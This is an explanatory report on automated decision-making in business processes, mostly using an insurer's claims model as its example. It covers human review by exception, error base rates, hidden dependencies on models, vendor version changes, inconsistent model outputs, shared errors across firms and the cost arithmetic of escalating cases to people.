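# Automated decisions without routine human review: oversight and monitoring of AI built into business processes

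## What it means to automate a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to decide individual cases, such as insurance claims or loan applications, without a person considering each case before the outcome takes effect. Some of these systems apply fixed rules written by programmers. Many now use a model, a program that applies statistical patterns learned from past cases to new ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

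Banks, insurers, retailers and public agencies automate decisions largely because they have more cases than their staff can handle. A claims handler who opens every file serves as a safeguard against mistakes, though a fallible one. Once nobody opens most of the files, the organisation needs another way to find and correct the system's mistakes.

### One claim, from form to payment

Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen, and the customer claims $1,400 through the insurer's app, attaching photographs of the floor and a plumber's invoice. Software extracts the policy number, date, cause of damage and amount from the documents. A model takes these fields as input and estimates the probability that the claim is valid, say 0.74. A rule then turns the estimate into an action. It might be to pay every claim that scores 0.70 or more and refuse the rest. The payment system sends the customer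 $1,400 from the insurer's claims budget, and the customer can repair the floor.

If the managers had set the threshold at 0.80, the same claim with the same score would have led to a refusal letter. Much of what people call the AI's decision is therefore a choice that someone in the company made months earlier. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution for this sort of reason, and they want a record that links every step from the source data to the effect.

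A person could be involved at any point in this process. The managers who chose the threshold did so before the claim existed. A clerk could check that the software read the invoice as $1,400 and not $14,000. A claims handler could review the file and the score and change the result before any money moves. A supervisor could watch payments go out and halt them. An auditor could review the file a month later, or the customer could complain and force someone to open it.

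Some of these positions are worth more to the customer than others. The clerk, the handler and a quick supervisor can still change the outcome before it takes effect, which is why the EDPS regards oversight of live operation as potentially the most consequential kind. The auditor arrives too late to do so, and the managers make a choice that applies to every claim without considering any individual one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

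### Classification, routing and forecasting

The kitchen claim is an example of classification, in which the system puts each case into one of a fixed set of categories, here "pay" and "refuse". An email filter that marks messages as spam also classifies. Routing sends a case to a place, a person or a queue. For example, when a caller mentions a stolen card, a bank's telephone system transfers the call to the fraud team. Forecasting estimates a future quantity. For example, a supermarket's system predicts tomorrow's bread sales in each branch, and the bakery bakes that amount.

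Classification looks like decision-making because the category assigned is often the decision. People tend to see routing and forecasting as more clerical, and firms may be more willing to automate routing. Insurance Times reported a survey on AI in insurance claims in which 36 percent of respondents used AI for triage and routing, compared with 22 percent for settlement and payment.

The queue a case is placed in can determine what happens to it. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency from their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. If no person is meaningfully involved, the ICO treats the triage itself as an automated decision. Patients ranked as less urgent wait longer, and with some illnesses the wait itself is harmful, even though nobody has been refused treatment. Poland's public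 employment service ran a similar system between 2014 and 2019. According to the EDPS, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups, which the service used to allocate different levels of support.

A forecast affects people through the decisions based on it. If bread is ordered automatically from predicted sales, a prediction that is too low leaves a branch short of bread. Similarly, if an insurer wrongly forecasts a quiet Monday and rosters six people for the telephones, callers may wait an hour. No file records a decision about those callers, so they have nothing to appeal against and an auditor has nothing to review. That arguably makes a bad forecast harder to catch than a bad refusal.

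The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw a usable line between clerical work and deciding. They interpret which uses of AI count as "high-risk" and so carry extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders, such as "travel itinerary", performs only a narrow procedural task and can fall outside the high-risk category. Software that scores or ranks the documents, or labels them as more or less useful, generally goes beyond such a task because it is likely to shape the assessment that follows. The guidelines are stricter about emergency calls. A system that only alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. A system that forecasts where emergency crews will be needed is high-risk only if its specific purpose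 is to decide when or where to send them.

The legal label is narrower than the idea behind it. The same draft excludes software that checks the validity of health insurance claims from its high-risk entry for insurance, while acknowledging that the outcome might affect people's enjoyment of their cover. Refusing a claim is a decision in the ordinary sense, whether or not the software is listed as high-risk.

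### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeated cycle of input, output and action. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in. A human over the loop sets the aims and reviews overall results. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "human-in-command" for much the same role.

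The loop metaphor is loose, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal test. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can intervene. In practice, one can ask what happens when the person does nothing. If a claim stays unpaid until a handler clicks "approve", the handler is in the loop. If the payment goes out unless the handler objects within a minute, the handler is on the loop. The two screens might look almost identical, but on a busy afternoon claims pile up in the first case, while in the second, payments go out that nobody has read.

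Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate no matter how routine it has become, so the label describes a person's position but not whether that person is paying attention. They also divide the on-the-loop role by timing. Someone who watches live can still stop a particular decision, while someone who reads the logs every week can only improve later ones. A third person may set limits in advance and revise them based on results, which comes close to being over the loop.

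Routine review means a person checks every case, or every case of a given kind, before the decision takes effect. Review by exception means a person checks only the cases picked out by a rule, a score or a complaint. The same process can then have a human in the loop for some customers and, for the rest, only a supervisor who oversees the process from a distance. For example, an insurer could truthfully advertise "a human in the loop" even if nobody reviews the decisions for nine in ten customers. It is therefore better to ask whether a person reviewed a particular decision than whether the system includes human review. In the ICO's reading of the law, ad hoc spot checks do not count as human involvement in the decisions that nobody checked.

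### Why organisations drop routine review, and what goes with it

The most obvious reason to automate decisions is volume. If reviewing a claim properly takes ten minutes, 10,000 claims take 1,667 hours, a full eight-hour day's work for about 208 people. Speed also matters, because a customer with a flooded kitchen wants to be paid this week and a bank that suspects a stolen card has seconds to act. The chief executive of Travelers, an American insurer, said in Carrier Management (2026) that more than half of all its claims are now eligible for straight-through processing, in which a claim goes from filing to payment without a handler, and that customers choose it about two-thirds of the time. That comes to at least a third of all claims, though the figures do not separate AI models from simpler software.

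Automation can also make decisions more consistent. People tire, get bored and weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a finding by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan that juvenile court judges gave higher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. A trained model normally returns the same output for the same input, and an organisation can audit and adjust the model's criteria. But a model that mishandles plumbers' invoices will repeat the mistake on every one until someone notices, whereas two hundred human handlers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

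When an organisation removes the people who handle cases, it loses their ability to correct errors, although the value of that correction varies. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to seize wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong, which is still a very poor result for a safeguard. The two groups may have contained different sorts of cases, so the gap is at best a rough guide to what the reviewers achieved.

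Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, most of which have little to do with accuracy. One is to give reasons for a decision. A handler who refuses a claim can write down why, and the customer can then dispute those reasons, whereas a score of 0.41 gives the customer little to dispute. The handler may have made up the reasons afterwards, but the customer and a later auditor can test even a poor reason.

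Handlers also recognise odd cases. A risk estimate for an operation may reasonably assume that blood transfusions are available, but a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them adjusts the estimate. A model might flag forty similar claims from one street on one night as organised fraud, while a handler who reads the local news knows that a water main burst. People build up this knowledge by handling ordinary cases, so an organisation that stops handling them may, after a few years, have nobody left who recognises an odd one.

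A human handler is also answerable for the decision, and with the handler's name on the file, the customer, the manager and the court know whom to ask. A company can abuse this by keeping a person in place mainly to take the blame, but removing that person without making someone else responsible is no improvement. Finally, handlers are slow, which limits the damage from a mistake. A bad instruction to a team of handlers spoils a few dozen claims before someone complains, whereas a bad threshold in an automated system can spoil thousands in a morning.

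### The errors in 10,000 claims

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to decide 10,000 routine claims a day, and the model errs on 2 percent of them, or 200. An error here is a decision that differs from the ground truth, the correct answer that a careful examiner with the full facts would reach.

A model that looks for claims the insurer should refuse can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a valid claim that it marks for refusal, which harms the customer, and a false negative is an invalid claim that it lets through, which harms the insurer. Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so a company under pressure to cut fraud can do so by wrongly refusing more honest customers, without any change in the overall error rate.

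That headline rate is also hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind the system is meant to detect. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 claims are bad, a base rate of 3 percent, and that the 200 errors split evenly. The model then catches 200 bad claims, misses 100, and wrongly refuses 100 good ones. It is right 98 percent of the time, but one in three of its refusals is a mistake. A system that paid every claim would be right 97 percent of the time. Now suppose that only 30 claims are bad and the model performs exactly as before on each kind of claim. It catches 20 bad claims and refuses about 103 good ones, so roughly five refusals in six are wrong. When a system is meant to detect something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if the system is good.

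The insurer cannot afford 208 reviewers, so it reviews by exception. Each day it uses a risk score, described later, to select the 800 riskiest claims and hold them for a person to review. At ten minutes per claim, this takes about 17 reviewers. Decisions on the other 9,200 claims take effect automatically.

| Group of claims | Claims per day | Model errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for a reviewer | 800 | 108 | 13.5% |
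| Decided automatically | 9,200 | 92 | 1.0% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

The score works well. The 800 claims it selects contain 108 errors, more than half the day's total in 8 percent of the files, while a random 800 would contain about 16. But even if the reviewers corrected all 108, which is optimistic, 92 wrong decisions would still go out that day, and about 23,000 over a year of 250 working days. A real insurer would not know the figure of 92. It would see only the errors its reviewers found and those customers complained about, and would have to estimate the rest.

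## How business processes come to depend on a model

When the insurer first switched on its claims model, it could have switched it off the same day, because about two hundred handlers still worked there and knew how to decide a claim for a burst pipe. A few years later, the insurer probably no longer has that option. The claims model has become an embedded model, meaning that its output feeds directly into a business process that would stall or change without it. Managers rarely plan this dependence. It develops through small decisions that each look sensible at the time.

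### From useful tool to necessary part

Dependence on a model begins when other teams find uses for its output. At first only the payment rule uses the claims model's score. Then the finance department notices that the scores predict next month's payouts and starts using them to decide how much cash to hold. The fraud team sorts its investigations by the same score. The app's designers add a message, "we expect to pay you today", for any claim that scores above 0.90. None of these teams needs permission, because the scores sit in a database they can all open.

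Staffing and budgets also adjust to the model. The insurer once needed 208 people to review every claim and now needs about 17. It can make that reduction without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing people who leave. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use the firm's Claude models, describes a similar pattern of few layoffs and reduced hiring. It also finds that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, so they are probably further along in using AI than most firms.

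Meanwhile, the old procedure lapses. The claim form used to ask for a neighbour who could confirm the damage, but the model doesn't use the answer, so someone deletes the question to shorten the form. Nobody updates the handlers' manual, and the people who could work without the model forget how or retire. The firm also loses the corrections its handlers made informally. TechTarget's *AI didn't break enterprise systems -- it exposed them* argues that older processes worked partly because people compensated for bad data, whereas a model given bad data still produces a confident answer.

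By now, switching the model off would delay most claims. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each claim gets through 48 in a day, so 17 reviewers can decide 816. The other 9,184 claims wait, and after a working week about 46,000 customers are waiting for money. Suppose a supervisor suspects that the model's error rate has doubled from 2 to 4 percent. That would mean 200 extra wrong decisions a day, but switching the model off would delay more than 9,000. Most managers would leave it running while they investigated, and they might be right to. But without anyone having decided to, the insurer now tolerates a level of error that it would have rejected when it had 208 handlers.

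### How much business use is automated

There seem to be no good figures on how many organisations have reached this point. The closest substitute is the Economic Index, in which Anthropic classifies samples of the requests that people and companies send to Claude. Companies build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business uses through the API showed automation patterns, compared with about half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website.

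In a later edition, which used data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that automated use still dominated API traffic. Office and administrative tasks had risen by three percentage points since August, to 13 percent of that traffic, which the company took as a sign that businesses were automating back-office work such as document processing and email management. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* describes a sharp fall in the automated share of API use over the next three months. The company's programming tool, Claude Code, had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic over the same period, so the fall may be due more to the added programmers than to companies returning automated work to staff. Sales outreach workflows at least doubled their share of API traffic in those three months, as did workflows for automated trading and market monitoring.

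None of these percentages measures how often a person reviews the output. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* counts a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. That category includes both a clerk who requests a translation and then checks every line, and a program that requests ten thousand translations and sends them to customers. The 77 percent therefore shows only how readily businesses hand over whole tasks.

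The volume of AI output alone can make full human review impractical. Anthropic is an extreme case because it sells the technology and has rebuilt its work around it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

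### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

Engineers understood much of this before large language models existed. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which applied the idea of technical debt (the future work created by engineering shortcuts) to systems built around trained models. The paper is now a historical account, but the problems it describes persist.

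One of these problems is unstable input data. A model often takes its inputs from a source that another team controls, and even an improvement to that source can make the model's decisions worse. Suppose the software that reads invoices has always left out sales tax, and the claims model was trained on those low amounts. When the team responsible for the software fixes the mistake, the invoice amounts sent to the model rise 8 percent overnight. The model still compares them with what repairs cost in the old data, so it begins to refuse more valid claims. Engineers can prevent this by giving the model a frozen version of the input until they have retested the model, but they then have to maintain two versions.

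Sculley and colleagues used the term "undeclared consumers" for people and systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. The insurer's finance department and app designers are undeclared consumers, so the claims team can't warn them about a change.

The paper's best-known phrase is "changing anything changes everything". In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually alter the tax calculation without affecting the address check. A trained model combines all its inputs into one estimate, so when engineers add an input and retrain it, the influence of every other input can shift. If the insurer adds the age of the building's plumbing, the photographs may count for less, and the kitchen claim from the previous section may score 0.69 instead of 0.74 although nothing about the claim has changed. Teams sometimes make this worse by building a second model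 to correct the first model's errors on certain cases, such as claims from shops. Improving the first model can then make the scores for shop claims less accurate, because the second model still corrects for errors that no longer occur.

### A new category and a shrinking roster

These dependencies can combine to cause harm without producing an error message. Suppose the insurer's customers send 2,000 messages a day and a routing model sorts them into four categories. The "claim progress" category receives 600 messages a day. Each member of the team that answers them can handle 60 a day, so the team needs ten people. A forecasting program sets the roster for each category by averaging the daily message count over the past 20 working days, dividing by 60 and rounding up.

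The routing team adds a fifth category, "repairs", because a manager wants to know how many customers ask about builders. From then on, 180 of the 600 daily messages carry the new label, although the same ten people still have to answer them. The forecasting program counts only the four old categories, so demand for these ten people appears in its data to have fallen from 600 messages a day to 420.

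| Working days since the change | Forecast for "claim progress" | People rostered | Messages left unanswered that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 555 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 510 | 9 | 60 |
| 15 | 465 | 8 | 120 |
| 20 | 420 | 7 | 180 |

After four weeks 1,140 messages are waiting, nearly two full days' work for the original team, and the backlog is growing by 180 a day. Yet each program has done what its makers intended. The routing model labels the messages correctly, arguably better than before, and the forecasting program receives valid numbers and averages them properly. A manager who checks the forecast's accuracy would find it improving. On the first day it predicts 600 "claim progress" messages and 420 arrive, an error of 180. By day 20, when the roster is at its worst, it predicts 420 and 420 arrive, so the measured error is zero.

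Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning that the results are wrong or harmful while every component keeps running normally. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, notes that a model's performance can decline when its data change while standard readings such as processor and memory use stay normal. Conventional monitoring was developed to detect programs that crash or slow down, and a model that starts giving bad answers does neither. Statistical tests for drift, a change in the data after launch, might flag the drop in "claim progress" messages, but the routing team would dismiss the alarm because it expected that drop.

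A much cruder check would work better here. Each night a program could compare the number of messages received with the total across the categories that the forecast uses. Both figures would be 2,000 until the change, then differ by 180 on the first day. The check doesn't require knowing which labels are correct, but someone has to know that the forecast depends on them, so a plain list of who uses each model's output may be more useful than a sophisticated alarm.

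### Renting the model from a vendor

At the insurer described so far, employees made all the changes, and a determined manager could have found out who did what. That gets harder when the company rents a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks from written instructions, through an outside vendor's API. The most important component then belongs to another company, which changes it on its own schedule.

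Vendors release new versions of their models and retire old ones, sometimes quickly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026, *Humanity's First Exam*) encountered this while building a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Between late June and late July 2026, they tried out their questions on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newly released Google model. Before they could run the final evaluation, Google had deprecated it and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, dropped the model from their results. A business whose software sent requests to the old name might not have noticed the change, because it would still have received answers.

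A new version is usually better on average, but it can also make errors that the old version didn't. Suppose the old version made 200 errors in the insurer's 10,000 daily claims and the new one makes 180. The new version might correct 80 of the old errors and introduce 60 new ones. The vendor can truthfully announce an improvement, even though 60 customers a day now receive wrong decisions on claims the old version would have handled correctly. The insurer's reviewers, who had learned where the old version tended to err, will look for mistakes in the wrong places.

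The company's own adjustments are also tied to a version. Staff tend to add lines to the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each case, to counteract particular habits. Suppose the old version read the date 03/04 the American way, and someone at a British insurer added a sentence telling it to swap the day and the month. A new version that already reads the date correctly may still follow that instruction and get the date wrong. Thresholds depend on the version too. The managers chose to pay every claim that scored 0.70 or more based on how the old version scored claims. If the new version's scores run slightly lower, the customer with the flooded kitchen gets a refusal letter even though nobody has changed the rule.

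A careful company keeps to one named version for as long as the vendor allows, then runs a few thousand past cases through the replacement and examines every decision that differs from the old version's. But the vendor sets the retirement date, and for an insurer that may fall in the middle of the storm season. The company also has to monitor components other than the model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that embedding a model in larger systems and workflows gives an organisation more to monitor.

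### The same question, asked again

Even if a company froze the model version, the prompt and the threshold, its outputs would still vary somewhat. Rao and colleagues describe the outputs of current AI systems as typically non-deterministic, meaning that identical input can produce different behaviour. Two runs on the same claim can differ because a language model, unlike a conventional scoring model, usually generates text by drawing each word at random from a set of likely candidates.

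Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much this matters on easy tasks. They wrote simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and added three close variants of each to make a family of four. They removed families whose original question fewer than three of four human testers could solve, as well as families with ambiguities or mistakes, which left 136 families, or 544 questions. They asked each of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic every question six times, without access to tools such as search.

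They then scored the answers in two ways. Single-try accuracy is the share of all attempts that were correct. The stricter score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with *c* correct answers in six runs, the probability that four runs picked at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

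where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of *c*. Six correct runs give a probability of 1, five give 5/15, or one third, and four give 1/15. The family's score is the product of the four questions' probabilities. A model that slips once in the 24 runs for a family is right 96 percent of the time, but scores only 33 percent on that family.

The five top-ranked models achieved 96 to 98 percent on a single try and averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 and 92.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 percent on a single try but only 63.0 percent on the strict score. Versions and settings made a large difference. Claude Fable's strict score rose from 49.7 percent in version 5.1 to 73.7 percent in version 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort, a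 setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A company might lower the same setting to save money.

The gap is easy to overstate. The test includes only questions that at least one model failed during development, so the scores don't predict performance on ordinary claims. An insurer decides each claim once, so the single-try figure is more relevant for counting errors. The results don't favour human clerks either. Individual human testers working without aids correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final set.

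Inconsistent answers from a model cause other problems for a business. Two customers with identical claims may get different answers, and a customer who appeals may win only because the second run came out differently. An auditor who reruns a claim may not be able to reproduce the original decision. Errors also compound when a process calls the model several times. If a claim passes through five steps, each correct 97 percent of the time and independent of the others, all five will be correct for only about 86 percent of claims.

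One safeguard is to run every claim twice and send disagreements to a person. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this would solve about half the problem. On average, roughly half the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model answered correctly on only some runs, and a second run has a fair chance of exposing those errors. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs. On those questions, two runs may agree on a wrong answer, which would then appear to be confirmed.

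The models' failed responses seldom showed that anything was wrong. Of 5,823 failed attempts, 95 percent were wrong answers, and the rest were refusals, cut-off responses or technical errors that software could easily detect. Another model checked one failed response for each question that a model got wrong, and found expressions of doubt in 39 percent of those from Anthropic's models, 14 percent from Google's and 7 percent from OpenAI's. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This is particularly relevant to an insurer that relies on photographs of damaged floors.

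### When many organisations make the same mistake

Models from competing companies also failed the same questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three variants had only 11 wrong answers in total.

Such overlap can be serious for a person who depends on several organisations. Suppose three insurers each wrongly refuse cover to one applicant in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly refuse only one applicant in a million. If they use the same model on the same information, they could all wrongly refuse the same one in a hundred. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal theory to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like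 the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

Using models from different vendors only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, which covered more models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are now old, but if greater accuracy still goes with more similar errors, the errors of today's better models may be even more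 alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which language models ranked real CVs and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject, so the 20 percent does not measure how many were treated unfairly. But it does show that applying to 20 firms that use a variety of models gives an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances of an interview.

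Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. For *N* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. Ten such forecasters are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a market of ten did no better than one working alone. The theory summarised in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) predicts perfectly correlated errors when institutions share a model. The measured correlation is lower, presumably because a language model's output varies from run to run.

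This weakens another popular safeguard, having a second model check the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overestimates their accuracy, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger when both models came from the same company. An insurer that uses one language model to audit another's claims decisions needs people to establish the correct answers for at least some cases, or it will not know how many errors the two models share.

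*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a fair objection to all such measurements, which is that agreement can only be called excessive relative to a baseline. The paper finds that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear depending on the baseline and on which models and questions the analyst includes. If some questions are hard, for example, independent models will fail them together. This matters a great deal when deciding whether to pay for a second vendor, since a different model won't help with a case that is hard for every model. The reason for the agreement matters less to an applicant who has been refused three times.

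Sharing a model can also have advantages. A regulator or a group of insurers can test one widely used model far more thoroughly than fifty obscure ones, and the vendor can fix a fault for every customer at once. If firms used fifty separate models, some owners would never learn that theirs had a problem. In a version of Kim and colleagues' simulation where each firm hired one person, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the strongest candidates had several offers to choose from. Firms hired best with the latest models from different companies, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.

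A shared model that is clearly more accurate is probably the better choice for most decisions, provided that people who are refused have some route that avoids the model. The argument about repair is weaker than it looks, because a repair affects prompts and thresholds as any new version does, and it comes only after someone has reported the fault. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring deployed AI. If fifty insurers each notice a few odd refusals and don't report them, the vendor may never learn of the fault.

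## How a system chooses the cases a person will see

The insurer's reviewers see 800 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, so what they can correct depends on which 800 they get. A system can rate a case as highly uncertain and still decide it, unless its makers have built in escalation, a mechanism that sends a case from the automated path to a person. Many people assume that systems refer unusual cases to a person by default, which the EDPS lists as a common mistake about human oversight.

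### Rules for escalating a case

The simplest mechanism is a fixed business rule. The insurer might send a person every claim that exceeds $10,000, involves an injury, or comes from a customer whose file notes a serious illness. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such rules into the specification of software built around AI agents, as checkpoints where the program pauses until a person responds. The surrounding software enforces the pause, so it doesn't rely on the agent to stop itself.

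Fixed rules work from the first day, and an auditor can read them without knowing any statistics. But they miss whatever their writers didn't think of and whatever the file doesn't record. A rule that refers seriously ill customers to a person will miss one who never told the insurer about the illness. Fixed rules can also refer many cases that don't need review. If a rule refers every large claim and the model decides most of them correctly, reviewers will spend much of their day agreeing with it.

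A system can send a person the cases where the model's confidence in its decision falls below a threshold. This requires a confidence score that tends to be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones, and past cases with known answers for setting the threshold. The method misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Researchers have also used a method called learning to defer, which trains a model to identify the cases people are likely to decide better than it can, as well as the cases that are hard for it. Sending a handler a blurred photograph gains little if neither the model nor the handler can interpret it, but handlers may be very good at spotting an altered invoice. The method needs records of what handlers decided on the claims used for training, together with the correct answers. An insurer that stopped routine review years ago no longer produces such records, and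 its old ones show the decisions of handlers who may have left.

Random selection needs only a random number generator and can find errors that nobody expected, but it is a poor way to fill a review queue because it finds far fewer errors than selection by risk score. A sensible insurer would probably use fixed rules to select the cases where a mistake would be worst, fill most of the queue using a confidence threshold, and reserve a small share for random cases to check the other two methods.

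### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the model has probability *p* of being wrong about a claim. A wrong decision costs *C*, a review costs *r*, and reviewers correct a share *k* of the errors they see, which is their catch rate. If nobody reviews the claim, the expected cost is *pC*. If someone does, the insurer pays *r* and still bears the cost of the errors that the reviewer misses, which comes to *r* + *p*(1 − *k*)*C*. Assuming that reviewers add no errors of their own, review is cheaper when

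*r* + *p*(1 − *k*)*C* < *pC*, or *p* > *r* / (*kC*).

Suppose a review costs $6 (ten minutes at $36 an hour) and a wrong decision costs $200. If reviewers catch every error, the insurer should escalate any claim with more than a 3 percent chance of error. That threshold rises to 4.3 percent if reviewers catch 70 percent of errors, and to 10 percent if they catch 30 percent. Worse reviewers should therefore see fewer claims, which may surprise managers who order more reviews after a bad month.

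*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits the original reject rule to Chow (1970), who worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case. Chow's rule gives each rejected case a fixed penalty, so it matches the formula with *k* = 1.

Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn a correct decision with probability *h*, the threshold becomes (*r* + *hC*) / ((*k* + *h*)*C*). With a catch rate of 70 percent, overturning one correct decision in a hundred raises the threshold from 4.3 to 5.6 percent.

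The insurer gave up routine review because it would cost more than it saved. Reading all 10,000 claims would cost $60,000 a day, while the 200 errors among them cost only $40,000. Reviewing a random 800 would also lose money, because it would cost $4,800 and even perfect reviewers would save only $3,200 by catching the roughly 16 errors in the sample. Reviewing the riskiest 800 also costs $4,800, but saves about $15,000 at a 70 percent catch rate.

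A scoring model supplies *p* directly. The kitchen claim scored 0.74, so paying it is wrong with probability 0.26, and a person should review it under any of these thresholds. A claim that scores 0.65 needs review even more, because the insurer's rule refuses it and, if the score is accurate, that refusal is wrong with probability 0.65.

The best argument for the fixed rule about large amounts is that the cost of an error varies from claim to claim. If a mistake would cost $20,000 and reviewers catch 70 percent of errors, review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above roughly 1 in 2,300, and few models are that reliable. The result also depends on whose costs the insurer counts. A wrong refusal might leave the customer $1,400 out of pocket and without a usable kitchen, but cost the insurer only $40 in complaint handling. If the insurer counts only its own costs, *C* is $40, and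 a claim needs a 15 percent chance of error to justify review, even if reviewers catch every error.

### Coverage and selective risk

A threshold affects both coverage, the share of cases that the system decides automatically, and selective risk, the error rate within that share. The insurer's coverage is 92 percent and its selective risk is 1.0 percent, or 92 errors in 9,200 claims. A stricter threshold usually lowers both, because more claims go to people and the remaining claims are the easiest for the model. Researchers call this approach selective classification or selective prediction.

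The amount of coverage an organisation must give up depends on the quality of the confidence score. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several scores on answers from a small open model. Most of the questions had answers that appeared in a given passage. The model was right 81 percent of the time. For each score, they found the largest share of answers that could go out unreviewed while meeting an accuracy target.

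| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier that reads the model's internal state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Classifier that reads only the text (random forest) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| The same model judging its answer in a second call | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
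| Confidence the model states with its answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the best score was used with the 95 percent target, 43 percent of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 19 percent of all answers. The last two rows reflect a weak model, and a larger one would probably rate its own answers more accurately. These rows matter because asking a model to rate its confidence takes one extra line in the prompt, while the score in the first row requires access to model internals, which vendors of closed models usually don't provide.

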